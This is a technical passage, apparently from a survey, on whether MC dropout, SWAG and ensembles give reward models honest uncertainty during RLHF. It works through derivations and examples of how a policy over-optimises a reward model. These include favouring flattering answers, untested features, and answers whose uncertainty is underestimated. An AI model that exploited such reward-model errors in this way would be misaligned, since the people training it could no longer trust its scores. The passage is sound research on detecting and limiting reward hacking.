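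4. Estimate the first term with one random mask for each training example. The result is the ordinary dropout loss.
5. Approximate the second term. If the layers have many units, it is close to a constant plus a multiple of the squared weights in M, which is ordinary weight decay.

A developer who trains with dropout and the right amount of weight decay is therefore doing variational inference. Leaving dropout on after training samples networks from q. If q is close to the posterior, the standard deviation of these networks' scores is close to what it would be under the posterior. For regression, Gal and Ghahramani also add a constant variance for noise in the labels. A reward model doesn't need this term, because the Bradley-Terry probability already represents that noise.

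The right amount of weight decay depends on the prior and the size of the dataset. Gal and Ghahramani extend the derivation to classification losses, which have the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. The coefficient on the squared weights should then be (1 − p)l²/(2N), where N is the number of examples. With 62,000 comparisons, p = 0.1 and l = 1, the coefficient is about 0.000007. Any weight decay implies a prior, even if the developer sets it by habit and doesn't intend to choose one, and a weight decay of zero implies an infinitely wide prior.

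Reward-model training fits the argument poorly in two ways. Step 4 requires one sampled network per example. Each example is a comparison, so both answers and all their tokens should share a mask, but standard dropout code doesn't do this. The prior in step 1 is also centred on zero, whereas a fine-tuned backbone starts from pretrained weights that nobody wants to pull towards zero. Low-rank adapters fit this prior better because their contribution normally starts at zero.

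The derivation shows that training optimizes for the best member of the dropout family. A bigger limitation, which applies to every network, is that the derivation doesn't bound how far that member is from the posterior.

### Whether the approximation is well defined

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, found a gap in step 5. For any M, dropout can produce only finitely many networks. A normal prior gives any finite set of weight settings a probability of zero, so the KL divergence from the prior is undefined for every member of the family, and strictly speaking there is nothing to minimise.

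Gal and Ghahramani replaced each possible weight setting with a very narrow normal distribution of standard deviation σ. They note in their appendix that the divergence grows to infinity as σ goes to zero, but that computers cannot represent arbitrarily small positive numbers, so one can fix σ at, for example, 10⁻³³ and treat log σ ≈ −76 as a constant.

Hron and colleagues made this repair rigorous. They assumed that the target distribution has a continuous density and that q has at most countably many possible weight settings, all within a bounded region if there are infinitely many. As σ shrinks, the part of the divergence that goes to infinity is the same for every member of the family. Subtracting it leaves a finite quantity, which they call the quasi-KL divergence, and minimising this is a well-defined problem. Gal had proposed another repair in his thesis, rounding all weights to an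 ever finer grid, and it leads to the same quantity.

So the usual training objective can still be used, but without some of its guarantees. A true KL divergence gives a lower bound on the probability of the data, which statisticians use to choose priors and similar settings, but quasi-KL doesn't. Hron and colleagues suggest this might explain why users of dropout have to choose prior settings by validation error. They leave open whether minimizing quasi-KL gives a sensible approximation of the posterior.

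Their most severe result concerns a different method, Gaussian dropout, which multiplies units by normally distributed noise instead of deleting them. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) develops this method. The version that Hron and colleagues criticise uses a prior density proportional to 1/|w|, which has an infinite integral. They prove that the posterior also has an infinite integral if the likelihood is continuous and non-zero when some weight equals zero, as it is in ordinary networks. The proof doesn't apply to dropout with random zeros and a normal prior, where the posterior is well defined.

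Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the dropout family itself. They fitted a curve made of ten fixed bumps with unknown heights to noisy data they had generated from a model of the same form. In this linear problem, one can calculate the exact posterior. Dropout on ten weights gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible curves. None was the true one, so dropout gave the true model a probability of zero, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite. A normal distribution with independent weights had a divergence of 3.2, and one with all the correlations had 0.8.

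The zero probability is less damaging than it sounds because a pessimistic reward needs only a standard deviation, which a handful of networks can roughly estimate. An ensemble of five reward models also assigns zero probability to every network outside the ensemble.

A better reason for concern is that the 1,024 curves all come from one set of trained weights, with different subsets set to zero. Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest thinking of dropout as a different Bayesian model, in which every weight has an on-off switch. MC dropout fits the weights to the data but draws the switches from their prior, with the same probability p before and after training. The variation between samples therefore comes entirely from switches that the data never update.

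### A spread that need not shrink with data

The consequences are easiest to see with dropout before a linear head r = w·z, for which the variance of the score is, as before,

u² = (p/(1 − p)) · Σ wᵢ²zᵢ².

The factor p/(1 − p) is the variance of mᵢ/(1 − p), where mᵢ is 1 with probability 1 − p and 0 otherwise, and the terms add because the masks for different features are independent. The number of comparisons affects u only through w, which settles down as the data accumulate. Suppose the two answers in every comparison differ only in one feature, by 1, and the weight on this feature settles at 2. With p = 0.1, dropout gives u = 0.67 for that difference, whether there are a thousand comparisons or a hundred thousand. The posterior standard deviation would fall to about a tenth over the same increase in comparisons.

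Reinforcement learning researcher Ian Osband objected in 2016 that, at a fixed dropout rate, the spread of the samples need not shrink as data accumulate, so it doesn't behave like epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) puts his claim more generally, saying that dropout can't capture every type of uncertainty. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016), which uses dropout to estimate causal effects, warns that the dropout rate effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance.

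Redundancy reduces the spread u. If k identical features share the weight equally, each contributes 1/k of the score, and u falls by a factor of √k. The training loss encourages this sharing because masks then disturb the predictions less. In this simple model, u therefore measures how many features a score depends on. It is large for a score that depends on one feature, even if thousands of comparisons support that score, and small for one that depends on a hundred features whose behavior in a new kind of answer nobody has checked.

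### The Bayesian linear head

It helps to compare dropout with a method that does count the comparisons. For a linear head, the Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. *RewardUQ* includes this approach among the methods it compares. The covariance is H⁻¹, where H is the curvature of the total loss at the trained weights:

H = H₀ + Σₙ sₙ(1 − sₙ) · δₙδₙᵀ, and u² = zᵀH⁻¹z.

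Here H₀ comes from the prior, δₙ is the difference between the embeddings of the two answers in comparison n, and sₙ is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. Every comparison adds curvature in the direction in which its two answers differ. In directions where answers often differ, H is large and the uncertainty is small. In directions where they never differ, H keeps its prior value and the uncertainty stays as large as it was before training. (To cancel the arbitrary constant in the scores, z should be the embedding of the answer minus that of a reference answer, for dropout as well.)

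An invented example with two features shows how much the methods can differ. Let w = (2, 0), p = 0.1 and H = diag(100, 1). A prior standard deviation of 1 and about 940 comparisons give roughly this H if the two answers in each comparison differ by 1 in feature 1 and not at all in feature 2. Feature 2 might be flattery, if annotators only ever compared equally flattering answers.

Take one answer with z = (1, 0) and another with z = (1, 10). Both get a score of 2. Dropout gives

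√((0.1/0.9) · 2² · 1²) = 0.67

for the first answer, and exactly the same for the second, because the 10 is multiplied by a weight of zero. The Bayesian head gives √(1/100) = 0.1 for (1, 0) and √(1/100 + 100/1) ≈ 10 for (1, 10).

Dropout's uncertainty u is nearly seven times the Bayesian head's for the familiar answer, but only a fifteenth of it for the flattering one. If annotators would mark flattery down with a weight of −0.5, which is well within the prior, the true reward of the flattering answer is −3. The error is then 5, about 7.5 times dropout's u. Subtracting λu also leaves the two answers tied for any λ.

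### What tuning the rate can and cannot do

The standard reply to Osband is that the dropout rate p need not be fixed. A developer can choose it on held-out data, as *RewardUQ* did, or learn it. *Concrete Dropout* replaces the on-off masks with a smooth approximation so that gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. Its reported benefits include better-calibrated uncertainty in large models and no need for a grid search over rates. *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* also mentions treating the rate as a variational parameter.

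This reply largely answers the objection about the amount of data. In the variational objective, only the term that compares q with the prior favours a high dropout rate. The log-probability of the labels is a sum over all N examples, so it outweighs the prior term as N grows, and the best rate falls. The spread can then shrink with more data, as it should.

But changing a common dropout rate multiplies u by the same factor for every answer. In the example above, p = 0.0025 would give the correct 0.1 for the familiar answer, but also 0.1 for the flattering one. Raising p to 0.96 would give the correct 10 for the flattering answer, but also 10 for the familiar one. Learning a separate rate for each feature wouldn't help in this example, because feature 2 has zero weight and so adds nothing to the variance at any rate.

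The formula also has no terms that combine different features. Suppose long answers in the training data always have headings and short ones never do. The comparisons can determine the combined effect of length and headings, but not how much comes from each. A long answer without headings should therefore get a high u. The off-diagonal entries of H⁻¹ capture this, but dropout before a linear head has no equivalent terms.

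Held-out comparisons from the same source as the training data are unlikely to expose these failures, because few of their answers differ in flattery or in length without headings.

### Small weights and learned features

Real weights are seldom exactly zero. Weight decay pushes unused weights towards zero, but a head that starts from small random values and trains for one epoch will keep most of those values in directions absent from the training data. If w₂ is 0.02, a common scale for the initial weights of language models, the flattering answer's u rises from 0.667 to 0.670, and if w₂ is 0.5, it rises to 1.8.

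Small weights on many unused features can together produce a visible dropout warning. Suppose an unusual answer changes 1,000 unused features by 10 each, and their weights have a typical size of 0.02. Dropout then gives a u of about 2.2, but these random weights also shift the score, typically by about 6 points. The weights are left over from the initialisation, so the size of the warning depends on how large they happened to be.

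Training the backbone is a more fundamental change because it alters the features themselves. If representing flattery doesn't help the model fit the comparisons, the backbone may map the flattering and the plain answer to nearly the same embedding z. The Bayesian head would then miss the difference too, since it also uses z. Its advantage in the example assumes features that still separate the two answers.

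Dropout in earlier layers can do better than dropout before the head. Deleting a hidden unit changes the inputs of all later layers, which can activate inactive features or change the effective weight of features. The spread also tends to grow when an unfamiliar input produces unusually large activations. This probably happened when Gal and Ghahramani fitted atmospheric carbon dioxide measurements and then predicted values beyond the range of the data. The spread grew far from the data with ReLU units, whose output rises without limit. For tanh units, whose output levels off, they drew bands of eight standard deviations instead of the two used in the other plots, to make the spread easier to see.

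It is unclear how much of this behaviour carries over to reward models. Llama and Qwen models normalise the final embedding, which limits its overall size, so an answer can't get a high u from a linear head simply by being extreme. Instead, u depends on whether the embedding points towards features with large weights.

### Shallow networks between clusters of data

Dropout networks with hidden layers are harder to analyse, but *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proved several limits. Gal and Ghahramani's argument leaves open whether the approximating family contains a good approximation to the posterior and whether training finds it. The paper treats these as separate requirements.

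Their theorem on dropout covers fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs. For these networks, the variance of the output is a convex function of the input, so on a straight line between two inputs it never exceeds the larger of the values at the two ends. If the variance is low at two clusters of data, it must also be low on the lines between them, even where there are no data.

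The proof treats the first-layer weights as fixed. The variance is then a sum over hidden units, and each term is the variance of the unit's outgoing weight times the square of its activation. This is the linear-head formula with hidden activations in place of z. The square of a ReLU activation is convex, so a sum of such squares with positive coefficients is convex too. Dropout switches units off independently, so the outgoing weights have no correlations that could add negative terms and break the convexity.

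No prior, optimiser or dropout rate can remove this limit, because it holds for every member of the family. Foong and colleagues checked this by training networks of 50 hidden units directly on a target variance with a hump in the middle. The dropout network produced an almost constant variance. They also trained dropout networks in the usual way on two separated clusters of data and compared them with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but very accurate way to sample from the posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave much larger uncertainty between the clusters than at the data, while dropout's uncertainty was about the same in both places.

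In principle, dropout networks with two hidden layers do not have this limit. Foong and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide one can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous non-negative variance on a bounded, closed set of inputs. The theorem only guarantees that suitable weights exist. In their experiments with deeper networks, ordinary variational training could still produce too little uncertainty between clusters.

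The result for two hidden layers fails at any depth if dropout also acts on the inputs, because the variance then can't be very small at two points whose mean outputs differ a lot. This restriction is relevant to reward heads because dropout is commonly applied to the embedding, which is the head's input. In the linear case, the restriction is that u is at least |r|·√(p/(1 − p))/√n for an embedding of n features. With p = 0.1 and n = 4,096, this lower bound is only |r|/192, so the restriction has little practical importance for a wide embedding.

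The convexity theorem probably matters less for over-optimisation than its fame suggests. A convex variance can still grow outside the range of the data, and the 3,000-word answers that a policy has learned to write are outside that range. In an embedding with thousands of dimensions, few new answers lie between old ones, and Foong and colleagues say that the problem is worst when the data have few dimensions. The exact posterior of a linear head also has a convex variance, as the formula zᵀH⁻¹z shows, and that head handled the flattering answer correctly. The failure to register untested features is more worrying for reward models.

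### The directions that SWAG misses

SWAG bases its spread on how the weights actually move late in training. This may not make the spread reflect the data better, because the weights move only where the training loss pushes them.

With fixed embeddings and plain gradient descent without weight decay, every training step adds a combination of the differences δₙ to the linear head's weights, because the gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss for comparison n is −(1 − sₙ)δₙ. If the two answers in every training pair have equal values of some feature, that feature's weight never changes. In the two-feature example, w₂ is therefore the same in every snapshot, and SWAG gives it a variance of zero. If the snapshots of w₁ have a standard deviation of 0.1, SWAG gives u = 0.1 for both the familiar and the flattering answer, whereas the Bayesian head gives 0.1 for the familiar answer and 10 for the flattering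 one.

Weight decay hardly changes this. It shrinks w₂ by the same small fraction at every step, so w₂ may drift slowly towards zero across the snapshots, but the size of the drift depends on the decay setting and the learning rate, not on how uncertain w₂ remains given the data.

When the direction missing from the training data is a combination of features, the diagonal part of SWAG adds some spread. Suppose the training answers differ only by equal changes in two features, like the length and headings above. The two weights then move together, each with variance s². Along the tested direction, (1, 1)/√2, SWAG's variance is 1.5s². Along the untested direction, (1, −1)/√2, the snapshots have no variance, but the diagonal part moves the two weights independently and contributes 0.5s². SWAG's estimated uncertainty is therefore lower in the direction with no data than in the direction with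 data.

*On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2019) describes a simpler SWAG that keeps only the diagonal part of the covariance. Its weights are independent normal variables, and Foong and colleagues also have a theorem for that family, again assuming one hidden layer of ReLU units. If the line segment between two inputs passes through the origin, the variance at any point on it closer to the origin than both ends is at most the sum of the variances at the ends. The same bound holds for segments that cross at right angles a plane where one input coordinate is zero. The theorem doesn't apply to full SWAG, which keeps some correlations between weights.

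With tens of thousands of comparisons and an embedding of a few thousand features, it is unlikely that any direction is entirely missing. The more realistic case is a direction in which answers differ rarely or slightly. Let a be the average curvature of the loss in such a direction, η the learning rate and B the batch size. A step multiplies the distance from the optimum by 1 − ηa and adds gradient noise. Near the optimum of a model that predicts the annotators' probabilities correctly, the variance of this noise is about a/B per step, before multiplying by η². After many steps, the variance of the weights settles at roughly

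η/(2B), whereas the posterior variance is about 1/(Na).

The curvature cancels out of the expression for gradient descent, so even in the ideal case SWAG gives about the same spread to a well-tested direction as to a barely tested one.

A short run does worse, because the spread takes about 1/(ηa) steps to settle. With η = 0.01, that is 100 steps for a direction with a = 1 and a million steps for one with a = 0.0001. After 1,000 steps, the spread in the barely tested direction is less than a twentieth of the spread in the well-tested one. In the posterior with a wide prior, it would be a hundred times larger than in the well-tested one.

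### Adaptive optimisers and full fine-tuning

Most developers train language models with Adam or a similar optimizer, which weakens the argument about missing directions. Adam divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. If all comparisons differ along (3, 1), gradient descent moves the two weights only in that direction. Adam moves both weights by equal amounts, along (1, 1), and so moves them half as far in the untested direction (1, −3) as in the tested one. The snapshots therefore have some spread in the untested direction, but its size depends on the relative sizes of the gradients and has no particular relation to the range of weights that the data allow. If a feature never varies, the gradient of its weight is exactly zero, and Adam doesn't move that weight either.

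Full fine-tuning weakens the argument further because the embeddings change during training. Two snapshots with identical heads can score an unfamiliar answer differently, since each backbone computes a different z for it. The gradient directions also change as the network changes, so a direction missing early in training may appear later.

The number of directions is still small. Under plain gradient descent, an epoch of about 970 steps, as in *RewardUQ*'s main training set, can move the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model in at most 970 independent directions, and SWAG keeps the last 20 or so deviations. If an over-optimised answer gets its high score through the same weights training was still adjusting, SWAG may well detect it, but if the score comes from something the comparisons never tested, the saved weights contain little information about it.

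### Why the samples stay near one solution

Several reward models can fit the same comparisons by relying on different features. If longer answers in the training data also have more headings, one network might reward length and another might reward headings, with equal accuracy. Their scores for a long answer without headings would differ sharply, and a useful u should measure that difference.

Samples from a single SWAG run would rarely include both networks. The run starts from a trained solution, and each gradient step pulls the weights back towards low loss. A learning rate high enough to move them to a distant solution would probably damage the reward model. SWAG then fits one single-peaked normal distribution to the region the run covered.

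The thinned networks of MC dropout can be further apart in weight space, because deleting a unit is a large change, but they all come from one set of trained weights. A mask can remove length's contribution to the score, but it can't give headings a weight that training never gave them. Le Folgoc and colleagues similarly note that the dropout distribution always has many peaks, even if the posterior has only one. They add that it still can't represent a posterior that does have several, because a single set of weights determines where all the dropout peaks lie.

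An ensemble of separately trained reward models can include both solutions, but it has a weaker form of the same problem. Suppose its members are linear heads with different random initial weights. Gradient descent doesn't change the weights in a direction without data, so the members disagree there only as much as their initial weights did. With a typical initial weight of 0.02, the ensemble would add an uncertainty of about 0.2 for the flattering answer, far below the 10 that the prior implies.

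In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer add a fixed random network to each ensemble member and train only the rest, so that the members' predictions still differ where the data don't constrain them. They argue that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequential decisions, and that methods based on resampling the data have no source of uncertainty beyond the observed data. *RewardUQ*'s ensemble of small heads has a related penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights. Single-run SWAG and ordinary MC dropout have only one starting point, so neither can get variation between samples this way.

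## Theory: what optimisation does to an imperfect estimate

Even an accurate uncertainty estimate u does not restrain a policy unless it is subtracted from the reward. Once it is, optimising the policy favours answers for which u is too small. Short calculations show both effects, but they are indirect evidence about reward models because they use assumed errors rather than measured ones.

### Noise in the reward is not caution

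A developer might leave dropout on in the reward model during reinforcement learning and never calculate u. Each answer then gets one score under one random mask. A score that depends on a single feature will sometimes drop sharply, which might seem to discourage the policy from relying on that feature.

Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that it doesn't, in order to explain why heavy dropout had failed to protect an image generator. Write r_m(y) for the score of answer y under mask m. The mask is independent of the answer, so one can average over masks first:

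average over y and m of r_m(y) = average over y of r̄(y), where r̄(y) is the average of r_m(y) over all masks.

The right-hand side is ordinary reward maximisation with one fixed reward function, r̄. Adding a KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty doesn't involve the mask. The spread of the scores therefore has no effect on the optimisation, and the policy can exploit errors in r̄ as it would in any other reward.

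When dropout comes just before a linear head, r̄ equals the score without dropout, so the best policy stays the same. Dropout deeper in the network makes r̄ a different function, which could be a somewhat better reward, but the proof doesn't settle whether it is. Jena and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean the policy's collapse onto the highest-scoring output, which would also happen with a perfect reward.

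PPO meets the independence condition because the policy generates its answer before the reward model draws a mask, but best-of-n doesn't, because it selects an answer based on the noisy scores. When the reward model draws a fresh mask for each answer, best-of-n tends to favour answers with uncertain rewards, since a score that varies widely across masks has a better chance of being the highest.

A cautious reward must give low scores more weight than high ones. Suppose answer A scores 2 under each of five masks, while answer B scores 3 under four of them and −1 under the fifth. B has the higher mean, 2.2. A wins if the reward is the minimum, a low quantile, or the mean minus half the sample standard deviation, which gives B a reward of 1.3. A also wins if each score is capped at 2 before averaging, which lowers B's mean to 1.4. Each of these rules is still a fixed reward function with errors,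 but it gives less reward where the masks disagree.

### The pessimistic effective reward

Coste and colleagues tried three ways to combine an ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from one formula.

1. Treat the possible scores of an answer as a probability distribution p. Samples from p could come from an ensemble or, in principle, from dropout masks.
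2. Let an adversary replace p with another distribution Q to lower the average score, at a cost of β · KL(Q ‖ p).
3. Define the effective reward as the lowest value of (average score under Q) + β · KL(Q ‖ p).
4. Let Q* be proportional to p · e^(−r/β). For any Q, the sum in step 3 equals −β log E[exp(−r/β)] + β · KL(Q ‖ Q*), where E averages over p. The last term is zero when Q = Q* and positive otherwise, so the effective reward is

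   r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)].

This formula is called the entropic risk measure in finance and control theory. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2020), in *Entropic Risk Constrained Soft-Robust Policy Optimization*, had already used it to make policies averse to uncertainty about their environment.

When β is large, the adversary can't afford to change much and r̃ approaches the mean. As β goes to zero, r̃ approaches the lowest possible score. If p is normal with mean μ and variance σ², then Q* is also normal, with the same variance and with mean μ − σ²/β. The adversary has lowered the average by σ²/β, but the KL cost adds back half of that, σ²/(2β). The result is

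r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β),

which is the variance penalty of Coste and colleagues with λ = 1/(2β).

For other distributions this is only an approximation. Answer B's five scores have a sample variance of 3.2, which gives the following values.

| β | Exact effective reward of B | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −13.8 |

At β = 0.1 the approximation is far below −1, the lowest score any mask gave. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the approximation for small samples, because the finer shape of p is hard to estimate from so few scores.

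The β in step 2 need not equal the policy's KL coefficient. Hahami and colleagues tie the two for simplicity, so λ = 1/(2β) is a reasonable default but doesn't follow from probability theory alone. Pessimism is also a choice. They derive a second formula by treating e^(r/β) as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging it over p. This gives β log E[exp(r/β)], or μ + σ²/(2β) in the normal case, so uncertainty raises the reward. Preferring the pessimistic formula requires a reason to expect errors in one direction, which selecting answers by score provides.

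### A variance that is too small

The penalty is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so if the reported standard deviation is a third of the correct one, the penalty is a ninth of what it should be.

The optimal policy then magnifies the shortfall, because it weights each answer by e^(r̃/β). If the correct standard deviation is 1, the reported one is 1/3 and β = 0.5, the penalty is 0.11 when it should be 1, and the policy gives the answer 5.9 times its intended weight. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.28 when it should be 2.5, and the factor is about 67,000. Lowering β increases the penalty, but the underestimated standard deviation then inflates the answer's weight even more.

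Hahami and colleagues suspect that tuning λ freely has masked such miscalibration in practice, and say that calibration becomes essential once β fixes the penalty. They suggest training on graded preferences with the Brier score, the squared error of a predicted probability. This should improve the probabilities on comparisons like those in the training set, but it may not improve the variance estimates on the policy's answers.

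A stronger adversary doesn't solve the problem either, since Q can only reweight scores that have nonzero probability under p. In the earlier example, the head has weights w = (2, 0), and the flattering answer z = (1, 10) has a true reward of −3 if annotators dislike flattery. With a dropout rate of 0.1, this answer scores either 2.2 or 0. As β goes to zero, its effective reward falls only to 0, which is still 3 points too high. The plain answer (1, 0) ends up with the same effective reward.

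### Choosing the best of 1,000 answers

An error bar that was right for every answer before selection can be wrong for the answer selected. Suppose an answer's score is the sum of its true quality and an error, which are independent standard normal variables, and best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers.

The probability that the largest of n independent draws is below v is F(v)ⁿ, where F(v) is the probability for a single draw. For 1,000 standard normal draws, this gives an average maximum of 3.24. The scores here have a standard deviation of √2, so the winner's score averages 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so each averages 2.29 for the winner.

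An error bar of 1 was correct before selection, when only 2.3% of answers were overrated by more than 2 points, but about 65% of the winners are overrated by that much. Subtracting the same penalty, λ · 1, from every score doesn't change which answer wins or the error in its original score. λ would have to be at least 1.1 for n = 10, 1.8 for n = 100, 2.3 for n = 1,000 and about 3.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues used, to keep the penalised score from exceeding the winner's true quality on average.

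James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the general proof, which needs neither normal distributions nor independence. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's and its true value is no higher, so its overestimate is at least as large. If the estimates are unbiased, the best option's overestimate averages zero, so the winner's averages at least zero.

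If all 1,000 answers were equally good, the winner's error would average 3.24, because selection would act only on error. Greater differences in true value weaken the optimizer's curse. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results, but this pattern remained. Positively correlated errors also weaken the curse. For example, an error that raises the score of every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't affect which one wins.

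### The Bayesian reply

Under the assumptions above, a Bayesian would calculate the expected quality of an answer with score s as s/2. For the average winning score of 4.58, this gives 2.29, which is correct. Lu and Deng (2016), in *Demystifying the bias from selective inference*, study the same model and give the general factor as 1/(1 + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the errors.

The statistician Philip Dawid gave the underlying reason in 1994. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) quotes the passage. A posterior already takes all the data into account, so it stays the same whether one chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing the data. For a reward model, the data are the comparisons. If the posterior over the model's weights is right, and the policy's search used no information about the true reward beyond the comparisons, then the posterior mean of an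 answer's true reward is right on average, however long the policy searched for that answer.

This reply is correct, but it requires a correct posterior, starting with the size of each answer's error. In the simple example, shrinkage halves every score, which corrects the expectation but doesn't improve the choice, because the order stays the same. Shrinkage improves the choice when some answers have larger errors than others.

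Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 answers have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the other 100 have errors with a standard deviation of 3. The best score in the large group averages 3.6, with a true quality of 2.9. The best score in the small group averages 7.9, with a true quality of 0.8. Best-of-n on the raw score almost always picks from the small group. Correct shrinkage multiplies scores by 0.8 in the large group and by 0.1 in the small one, and usually picks from the large group. Subtracting three times the correct standard deviation from each score also usually picks from the large group. But if the method reports 0.5 for every answer, which is right for 90% of them, shrinkage multiplies every score by 0.8. The winner again comes from the small group, with an estimated quality of 6.3 and a true quality of 0.8.

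The prior also has to be right, especially under selection. Rasines and Young explain why a vague prior, normally the cautious choice, is risky here. Under a very wide prior, excellent answers are common, so a high score needs little correction. In the best-of-1,000 example, with a prior standard deviation of 10 instead of 1, the correction lowers the winner's score only from 4.58 to 4.54.

Even with the right prior, the guarantee holds only on average over cases that are likely under the prior. Rasines and Young simulated 90% intervals with a standard normal prior and kept only the positive estimates. Coverage was very poor for low true values, including some whose estimates were positive fairly often. Similarly, a reward model could be well calibrated on average over all prompts but far too confident on those where the policy has no good answer.

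Lu and Deng show that shrinking each score separately is safe only if true values and errors have the same correlation structure. Answers to one prompt probably violate this, because they tend to be similar in quality while some errors are specific to each answer. Suppose quality and error each have variance 1, half the variance in quality is between prompts, and the errors are independent. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers to one prompt then has an average score of 3.97. Shrinking each score separately halves it, which gives an estimated quality of 1.98, but the true quality averages only 1.32. Estimating each answer's quality from all the answers' scores together would fix this.

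Statisticians also disagree about when a posterior needs an explicit correction for selection. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes cases in which selection affects Bayesian inference. No correction is needed if each candidate has its own true value and error, as different answers do, but one is needed if the true value stays fixed while someone redraws the estimate until it looks good. An example of the second case is scoring a single answer under 20 masks and reporting the highest score, which would overstate the mean by about 1.9u if the scores are normal. Rasines and Young recommend always correcting, because it is often unclear which case applies. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) says that well-motivated priors are enough in many applications, but that checking their calibration is vital.

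Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where the distributions come from, which is a serious question for reward models. Under a prior centred on zero, taking an untested feature to an extreme is as likely to improve an answer as to spoil it. That is probably too optimistic for most features, since an answer with ten times the usual flattery is more likely to be worse than better. If so, even the exact posterior mean is too high for the answers that optimisation selects, and subtracting λu is a crude substitute for a better prior that nobody knows how to write down.

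### A penalty that grows no faster than the reward

So far the policy has chosen from a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning can also keep pushing in one direction. Take the linear head with w = (2, 0) and dropout at p = 0.1, and let the policy move along z = (c, 0) with c increasing. The reward is 2c and dropout's standard deviation is 0.67c. With λ = 2 the penalised reward is

2c − 2 · 0.67c ≈ 0.67c.

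Both rewards rise without limit as c increases, even if the true reward peaks at c = 3 and then falls. In this direction, the penalty only divides the reward by three, which has the same effect on the optimal policy as tripling β. Raising λ to 3 makes the penalised reward zero for every positive c. Above 3, the policy would avoid the feature altogether, including in the range where it improves answers.

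The Bayesian head from the earlier example has the same problem. Its standard deviation is 0.1c, so its penalised reward at λ = 2 is 1.8c, which rises even faster. Both heads are linear in the feature, so their uncertainty covers the slope but not the possibility that the true reward is nonlinear. ReLU networks behave similarly far from the data, where each sampled network is close to linear along any fixed direction, so the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance.

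A variance penalty stops the policy in this example because it grows with c². Hahami and colleagues' effective reward is 2c − 0.22c²/β, which peaks at c = 4.5β. But the stopping point depends on the dropout rate p and β, not on where the true reward starts to fall. Halving p to 0.05 moves the peak to c = 9.5β.

Under the dropout variance, each feature can add up to 9β to the raw reward before the penalty outweighs further gains, regardless of the feature's weight. With β = 1, a feature with a weight of 0.02 left over from initialisation can therefore grow to a value of 450. An optimiser would also tend to move towards answers that are slightly overrated for many reasons at once, because dropout's spread is smaller when a score draws on many features.

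Normalisation limits the size of the embeddings in Llama and Qwen models, so the policy would stop at that limit or where the KL penalty balances the reward. Neither stopping point is related to the reward model's error.

### What depends on the actual reward model

The proof about averaged masks holds for every reward model. When an unbiased error affects which answer wins, selection makes the winner's score too high on average. True quality doesn't necessarily fall as a result, because independent normal errors reduce the gain from selection but never reverse it.

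*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this result to other light-tailed distributions, in which extreme values are very rare. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as β goes to zero. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies reach an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, while being no better than it. They do this by producing an enormously overrated answer slightly more often.

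Two error distributions with the same standard deviation can lead to very different results. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is overrated by 31.6 points and the rest have no error. The root-mean-square error is 1, as in the normal example. The winner's true quality averages 1.5 for n = 10 and 2.3 for n = 100, but falls to 1.4 for n = 1,000, because an overrated answer then usually wins. An error bar of 1 on every answer would be right on average but wouldn't help avoid the overrated ones.

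Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts from a Llama 7B chat model, while the results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but 16,000 ordinary samples would probably miss a one-in-a-million flaw that reinforcement learning could still find. The distribution of scores also doesn't directly measure the errors, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of quality.

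Dropout or sampled weights could still help if u happens to be large on the answers with the largest errors. In the example with two groups, a correct u for the 100 risky answers was enough to avoid them. We can't tell from theory how often this happens in a trained reward model, because it depends on which features the network learned and which of them the policy exploits.

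## Experiments on supervised networks under distribution shift

Theory does not establish how often dropout or sampled weights give a high u where a real network is badly wrong. Researchers have studied this mostly in classifiers, because they can change a classifier's inputs in a controlled way and still know the right answer, as when a blurred photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog". None of these experiments involves training a policy or scoring answers with a reward model, so all of them are indirect evidence.

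### What a calibration score measures

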